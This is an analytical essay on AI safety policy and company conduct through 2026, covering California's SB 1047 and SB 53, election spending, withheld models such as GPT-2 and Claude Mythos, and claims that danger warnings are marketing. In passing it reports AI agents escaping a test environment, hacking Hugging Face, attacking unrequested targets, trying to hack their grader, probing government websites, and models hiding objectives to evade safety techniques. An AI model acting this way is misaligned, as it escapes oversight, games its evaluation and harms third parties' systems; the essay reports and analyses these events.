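Some opponents of SB 1047 had never claimed to fear a catastrophe, so opposing the bill did not make them hypocrites. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed existential risk as an "illusion" promoted by "a handful of delusional think-tanks". Whether or not he was right, his opposition to the bill followed from that view. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill, was similarly consistent. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had published an essay in 2023 arguing that AI would not destroy humanity.

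Meta behaved in much the same way in Europe, where in July 2025 it refused to sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. But that same month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and in summer 2026 the company disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. If Meta keeps opposing safety laws, it will have to either drop LeCun's premise or explain why these events do not undermine it.

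Other opponents worried about how the bill would affect companies that publish their models for anyone to download. These companies cannot switch off other people's copies or control how people modify them. Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but a developer could still have faced legal trouble over a modified version. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had founded an AI startup, opposed the bill partly on these grounds. She clearly did not oppose all regulation, since she then helped lead the expert group whose recommendations shaped California's next law.

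One way to tell a design objection from an excuse is to check whether the critic proposes another way to address the same danger. Anthropic did so in detail, and accepted the bill once Wiener had made most of the changes it asked for, though those changes also weakened the bill and so made it cheaper for Anthropic to follow. OpenAI proposed that a different legislature handle the issue, which is much less specific. Meta's leading scientist thought catastrophic risk was imaginary, so the company had no need to propose a way to address it.

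OpenAI comes out worst on this test, but I would not call its conduct in 2024 a flat contradiction.

 Altman had asked for licensing by the federal government, and someone who wants that can still oppose a state bill.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's reversal

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. He expanded the bill in July, and *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) presented it as a transparency measure that followed the expert group's advice to "trust, but verify". Newsom signed it that September. The law lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose what they are doing so that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Contributors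 to that work have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so this defense comes from people close to the industry and its oversight.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a law that lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover the small companies OpenAI had worried about. These developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The text of *SB 53* exempts the incident reports from the state's public-records law,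 so the public cannot demand to see them.

California's SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban is weak. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic takes in about that much every eight minutes at its 2026 revenue. The embarrassment of an official finding that it lied is probably a greater threat to a company than the fine.

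California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards did not apply to that model. The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, since vague rules give a company more room to argue that it complied.

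A more serious gap appeared in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Wiener told Mission Local that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 might have covered the hack, because it would have required reports when a model acting on its own raised the risk of a critical harm, though OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not raise that risk.

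On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect them better against cyberattacks throughout development. OpenAI said such safeguards had already brought it "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems and who warned that the new duties could form a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had itself argued against state rules in 2025 on the grounds that they would put small companies at a disadvantage. Kimura thought the proposal might both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary, which seems right.

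The company then gave a misleading account of its history. On September 9, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". That is true of OpenAI's position after the law passed, but a reader would not guess that the company had fought the bill. Lehane acknowledged no change of position on SB 53, though he did admit that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four newer California bills it was now backing, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI's abilities.

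Altman's attitude to government checks had changed as well. That month he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A voluntary review is much milder than the compulsory vetting he had called disastrous, so he could hold both views. OpenAI's request for mandatory national testing is harder to reconcile with his 2025 testimony, but the company's stated reason fits the facts, because its own models had just broken into another company's systems.

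### Money in the 2026 elections

People in the AI industry also tried to influence who would write the next laws. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports national AI standards in place of separate state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Meta funded its own super PACs, which Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists separately.

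A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden spending this money on campaign advertisements, which many people had assumed it would fund. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC side. Anthropic explained the July donation by saying that "transparency alone is insufficient" given how fast AI was advancing, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* reports. The company had endorsed SB 53, a transparency law, ten months earlier, so it too was asking for more than it had previously accepted.

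The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that the side favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million and the other side $22 million. About $21.3 million of the primary money was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First supported him, and he lost in June.

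By September, Lehane was listing the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI had supported, although Brockman, the company's president, had helped fund the campaign against the act's author. Brockman gave as an individual, so OpenAI did not strictly contradict itself, but that distinction would probably do little to reassure a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill.

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. By October 26, it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

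Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who had been their biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in reading them that way, and the candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI groups had together spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

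The advertisements mostly concerned immigration, health care and Donald Trump, according to Particle News, so voters would have learned little about AI from them. The spending was a message to politicians about what might happen to them if they wrote a safety law. It may also have drawn attention to AI in New York, where Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

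## Models withheld as too dangerous, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI companies sometimes finish a model, describe the harm it might do, and keep most people from using it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos in April 2026. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed OpenAI's announcement and later helped to found Anthropic.

If a company withholds a model and no disaster follows, the company may have exaggerated the danger, prevented the harm, or described a danger that only later models would pose. The most useful check is to see what happens when someone else releases a comparable model without restrictions.

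### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2 could continue almost any piece of writing that a user began. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It scored 70.7% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, above the previous record of 63.7% but below the human score of over 92%. Its writing was unreliable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, that it could do badly on technical ones, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

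OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails. It said it could imagine these uses but gave no example of anyone using GPT-2 in these ways. With the announcement, it published a technical paper, test scores, a much smaller version of the model, and sample texts that its staff had picked by hand, as it admitted in a footnote.

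In that announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications", described its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an experiment, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". The next day, The Independent ran the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributes the phrase to OpenAI, in quotation marks. OpenAI bears some responsibility for this, because people will reasonably assume that a company that withholds a program for fear of fake news considers it dangerous.

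In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions so that people could study each one before the next came out.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Its main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It feared deceptive or abusive text on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | The risk was lower than with the full model, and many others could already build an equivalent |
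| August | 774 million | It had found no attempts at misuse and several useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the text was only slightly more convincing than before |

Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the model's risks. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group surveyed by Cornell University researchers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, so the result is better evidence of what a propagandist could do with the model than of what the model could do alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies.

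Cornell later scored the credibility of text from the three largest versions of GPT-2 at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But a company that compares each version only with the one before it can reach a high level of risk through a series of small steps. OpenAI did have other evidence, though, including nine months without clear misuse.

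Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, argued that delaying GPT-2's release did more to slow work on countermeasures than to stop people from copying the model, because models of this kind were the best tools for detecting the text they produced. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, approved of a gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

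By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers of similar models, including Etzioni's institute, followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest versions. But Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a full-size copy, *OpenGPT-2*, that anyone could download.

That copy gives us something close to the check described above. People could use a model of GPT-2's full size from about the end of August, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. The copy may have been worse than the original, few criminals may have heard of it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Still, withholding GPT-2 in February probably prevented little harm.

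OpenAI's main mistake was probably about timing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, described receiving obviously wrong security reports written by AI, which is close to the automated spam OpenAI had imagined. Clark looked back at the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He thought that well-founded forecasts of harm from AI do come true at some point, but that people are bad at judging when, on what scale and how severely. He called this "a big problem" for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify policy today.

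GPT-2 may have mattered more as a precedent than as a model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that staged release was not very useful for something so easy to replicate, but might give later projects an option to consider. At first, the industry mostly tested models, added safeguards and then released them instead. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through its own servers so that it could cut off users who misbehaved, which it could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

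### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had not specifically trained it for hacking, but it was very good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that it had done both in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

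The feared harm was more concrete than in 2019. If anyone could buy such a model, criminals might exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if AI companies released these models carelessly.

Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 more organisations that maintain important software also got access. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises them up to $100 million in usage credits. No one else got access, including Anthropic's paying customers, so the restriction was stricter than keeping a model's parameters private. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped eventually to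 let its users have models of the same class, according to a passage quoted by Willison, an independent software developer. He remarked that calling a model too dangerous was "a great way to build buzz" but expected that the caution was justified this time.

Anthropic published far more evidence than OpenAI had, but outsiders could check little of it at first. Developers had not yet patched over 99% of the flaws the model had found, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published digital fingerprints of various unreleased reports, which would let Anthropic prove later that it had those exact documents in April, but not that the flaws they described were serious or even real.

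### The missing error rate

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given any false-positive rates. The rate of false positives, meaning reported flaws that aren't real, matters because a tool that flags everything will find every flaw but be useless. Khlaaf also said the restricted release made it harder for experts to verify the claims independently.

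Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, similarly complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. A sample of 198 can support an estimate about thousands if it is representative, but this one may not have been, because Anthropic sent human reviewers the flaws it ranked as most severe.

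Larger checks followed. In May, Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), included results from six outside security firms. Around September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) examined the company's public ledger of flaws, which by then included severity ratings from the software's maintainers.

| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
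|---|---|---|
| Contractors for Anthropic, April | 198 reports | They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases |
| Mostly outside security firms, May | 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were high or critical |
| Software maintainers, by about September | Flaws that both they and the model had rated | Maintainers rated 51.3% as high or critical, and the model 91.5% |

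The percentages cover different groups of flaws, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model was usually right about whether a flaw existed and often overstated its severity. Anthropic's April figure for severity made the findings look more reliable than they later proved. The reported number of severe flaws was better supported, since reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in freely available software alone by May.

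The 90.6% figure partly addresses Khlaaf's concern. Schneier wanted to know how many mistakes the model made before any filtering, and the figure doesn't show that because Anthropic first had a second copy of the model discard weak reports. I think the filtered figure matters more in practice, since nobody has to read the discarded reports.

Results also varied between projects. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

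### What outside tests found

Khlaaf's worry about independent access proved only partly justified, because the British government was able to test the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

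Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured skill at writing exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

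The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may partly reflect more searching, since Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million of free computing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. The security startup AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Curl's lead maintainer, whose project had already used other AI tools, saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had.

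Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's review gives that second claim some support, although it found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. The model's largest advance was in exploiting vulnerabilities, so the review does not support a broader conclusion that it was nothing special. Exploitation also matters most in deciding whether to restrict a model, because someone who finds a vulnerability but cannot exploit it is much less of a threat.

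### The flaws that nobody had time to fix

Project Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, so its success depends on how many flaws they fixed. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to the maintainers of freely available software, who had patched 75 of them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The Star's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who considered the volume of findings a bigger challenge than the model itself.

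About five months after the launch, maintainers had still fixed fewer than 2% of the findings. Garrity counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Garrity's employer sells data on software vulnerabilities, but these numbers came from Anthropic's public records.

Garrity also noted that the ledger had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, 245 against 202, and questioned whether over 90% of the findings could be genuine. That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because rejecting a bad report usually takes much less time than fixing a real flaw. Withdrawn findings made up about 9% of the ledger, roughly in line with Anthropic's stated error rate, though maintainers may still reject more.

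Companies that were fixing their own software did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. So the head start seems to have been valuable to organisations with paid security staff, but of limited use so far to the volunteers whose code many of them rely on.

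### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published a result that was much easier to check. It concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which is a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. An international team that included Leiden University researchers designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

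 The US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as a future standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. According to Anthropic, the expected work of breaking the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended. Its main appeal was efficiency, and longer keys would have removed much of that. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published it (The Hacker News, 2026).

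Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, called the result "very meaningful" and noted that the attack used well-known mathematical tools, which the model had applied more thoroughly than people had. Anyone could run the code against the weakened version to see whether it recovered the key. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a reduced form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The blog considered that a small advance, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

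The HAWK case is strong evidence, independent of Anthropic's word, that Mythos Preview could do expert research. It is less useful for judging whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model, because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything and NIST's review is meant to find weaknesses before adoption. One could even use the case to argue against the restriction, as Cohen did with GPT-2, because cryptographers might have exposed more weak designs if more of them had been able to use the model.

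### From restriction to general release

On May 22, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks later, in June, it released such a model to the public. *Behold Mythos!* describes the launch of two versions of the model, Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5 for general use with strict limits on what users can do. The change was abrupt, though Anthropic had said in May that it expected a general release "in the near future". It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under the same arrangement in November.

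A less flattering explanation for the original restriction is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone. This is plausible, since the company has since admitted underestimating how much it would need. But a shortage would not explain why, in the June release, Fable 5 refuses some hacking tasks that Mythos 5 will do, because the two are the same model. Anthropic may have restricted the model in April both because it was dangerous and because computing power was short. Whether it also wanted the publicity remains an open question.

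Independent tests confirmed that Mythos Preview could already do much of what Anthropic feared, at least against weakly defended systems, whereas OpenAI had mostly speculated about what people might do with GPT-2. But Anthropic overstated the severity of many of the software flaws Mythos Preview found, and the model's lead over others in finding them remains uncertain.

It is still unclear whether the restriction prevented any attacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, as sceptics pointed out, but that model was considerably worse at writing exploits. A better test would be a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone could download and run without safeguards. The possible results would point in different directions:

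- If successful attacks did not increase, even with a stronger model, Anthropic probably exaggerated the danger.
- If attacks increased soon after the release, and organisations with early access to Mythos Preview suffered less than similar ones without it, the precaution probably helped.
- If attacks increased only once a stronger model was available, Anthropic was right about the danger but too early, as OpenAI was with GPT-2.

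Finding similar organisations would be difficult, because companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase had large security teams long before Anthropic gave them access.

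## Whether company warnings are a sales strategy

Some observers suspected that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview partly for the publicity. They suspected the same motive in September 2026, when leaders of several AI companies warned that the technology might soon advance too fast for anyone to control.

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. Huamani (2026) reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought Anthropic and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) quotes Coxon's claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030. Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

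That Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the July attack on Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei proposed three steps:

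1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

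He added that pacing "does not mean halting" the training of models.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. On September 23, Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. ABC News reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted governments to regulate the most powerful models and require independent tests before release. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and within hours it said it had paused training its latest models.

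### What became of the pause and the share listings

OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which reported that training restarted on October 1. That would put the start of the pause around September 20, several days before the public heard about it. On September 27, four days before the reported restart, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the pause as a sign of the company's care. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 23, when OpenAI said it had tightened security and cut the models off from the internet.

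It was also OpenAI's second pause in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had described the first in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had therefore slowed down before Coxon resigned or Amodei wrote his essay. Both pauses look more like responses to particular accidents than like the general slowdown Amodei proposed.

Both companies had started preparing to sell shares well before the warnings. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted confidential draft papers for a listing, and AP (2026) reported about a week later that OpenAI had done the same. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed. Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*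 (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027. The suspicion that a company timed its warnings to help sell shares therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, but the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had both just happened and could also explain Anthropic's timing.

### The same dispute in 2023

Much of this argument had happened before. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Neither Altman nor Amodei signed it. Amodei now writes that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

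Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published it on May 30, 2023. The head of Google DeepMind also signed, as did hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI.

Critics responded with accusations similar to those made in 2026. An editorial in *Nature* that June asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying". Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's main AI research team, said large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models.

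The 2023 statement was hard to test for self-interest because it did not propose a policy, so nobody could work out which companies would gain from it. The 2026 warnings are easier to test because Amodei attached a plan to his, and Anthropic soon had to describe the same dangers to investors.

### The accusations as arguments

Critics attribute three different motives to the companies, and each motive would lead a company to behave in a different way.

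| Accusation | The argument | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | Customers and investors want the most powerful AI. A system that could end civilisation must be very powerful. So a warning makes the product more attractive. | Companies warn most loudly when they are selling, and warnings raise demand |
| Danger brings favourable rules (regulatory capture) | A frightened government will regulate. Large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot, and the companies that raised the alarm will help to write the rules. | Companies propose rules that hurt rivals more than themselves, and keep supporting them when lawmakers take an interest |
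| Distant danger distracts from present harm | Lawmakers and the public can pay attention to only so much. Talk of a future catastrophe leaves less room for the harm that AI does now. | Companies stress remote dangers and avoid current ones, and attention to current harm falls |

### Danger as advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 to criticize mainly academics and journalists who believed the industry's boasts and recast them as dangers. The term fits Amodei less well, because he is in a much better position than a journalist to know what Anthropic's models can do. It also implies that the claims are inflated, which critics have to show separately.

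Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the argument without that assumption. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. "If AI can wipe out civilization", he writes, it can surely handle some of your emails. This is a poor reason to buy software, since Epoch AI found that the best models still failed to do whole tasks to its standard. But it may still influence people, and investors are usually betting on future models anyway.

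But Serazio's own research does not support his argument. He studied more than 70 recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Advertisers suggested using AI to organise a book club or write a eulogy. If fear of extinction sold AI to the public, the commercials would probably at least hint at it.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better place to look for a pitch to investors. Mills reports that its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The length probably reflects legal caution, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its own risk section. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus closely and thought it played the danger down "quite a lot". He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic mostly tried to sound like a normal company.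 Mowshowitz worries a great deal about extinction, so he may have wanted more than most readers would. Still, if Anthropic believed that danger attracted investors, it missed an obvious opportunity to emphasize it.

Much of what the prospectus does disclose is also unflattering. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure whether they are safe. Anthropic also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Few customers want to hear that a product may deceive its developers, even if a company might enjoy a reputation for building something powerful.

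Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That gain was close to the average for new US listings since 1980, which is nearly a fifth by the count of Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. It is more impressive given that US share indexes reached seven-month lows at about the same time, but investors also had Anthropic's very fast revenue growth to consider. The price is therefore weak evidence of whether the warnings helped.

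Other companies sell AI with the opposite message. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, and Uljan Sharka of Domyn called the American companies' warnings a lie. If talk of extinction reliably brought in money, these competitors would have good reason to issue the same warnings.

The accusation that company warnings are a sales strategy is more convincing for narrower claims. When a company says its model can break into almost any computer system, a bank's security staff can see what they might buy, which is why Mythos attracted so much commercial interest. But a warning that nobody may be able to control AI in a year doesn't describe anything a customer could use.

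### Danger as a route to favourable rules

David Sacks has made the charge of regulatory capture for longer than most. In October 2025, as the White House's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By September 2026 he co-chaired a council that advises President Trump, who had called talk of risks to humanity a hoax. ABC News reports that Sacks blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and strict AI regulation could cost startup investors money, so he is not a neutral judge of other people's motives.

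Amodei's second step is the best support for this accusation. If the leading companies agree to limit their pace, those now in front will probably stay there. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

A sincere company would probably propose the same thing, because if it slowed down alone, a less careful rival could overtake it and the world would be no safer. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Mowshowitz later concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down by itself. These observations are a fair reason to doubt how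 much Anthropic will give up for safety, but they don't show whether it is insincere or thinks that slowing down alone would be pointless.

The details of the proposed rules are more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test and audit them.
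- Evaluators must have access like an employee's.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Developers must pace their progress more generally.

Testing and auditing could burden a small company, depending on which companies the law covers. The speed limit would mostly restrain the leaders, because few others are close to building AI that can improve itself. It would particularly affect Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. In the September essay, Amodei had written that developers must pursue this process "very carefully, if at all".

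Those two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can plan to do something carefully. But an investor would conclude that Anthropic has to do it, while a reader of the essay might think Anthropic was prepared not to.

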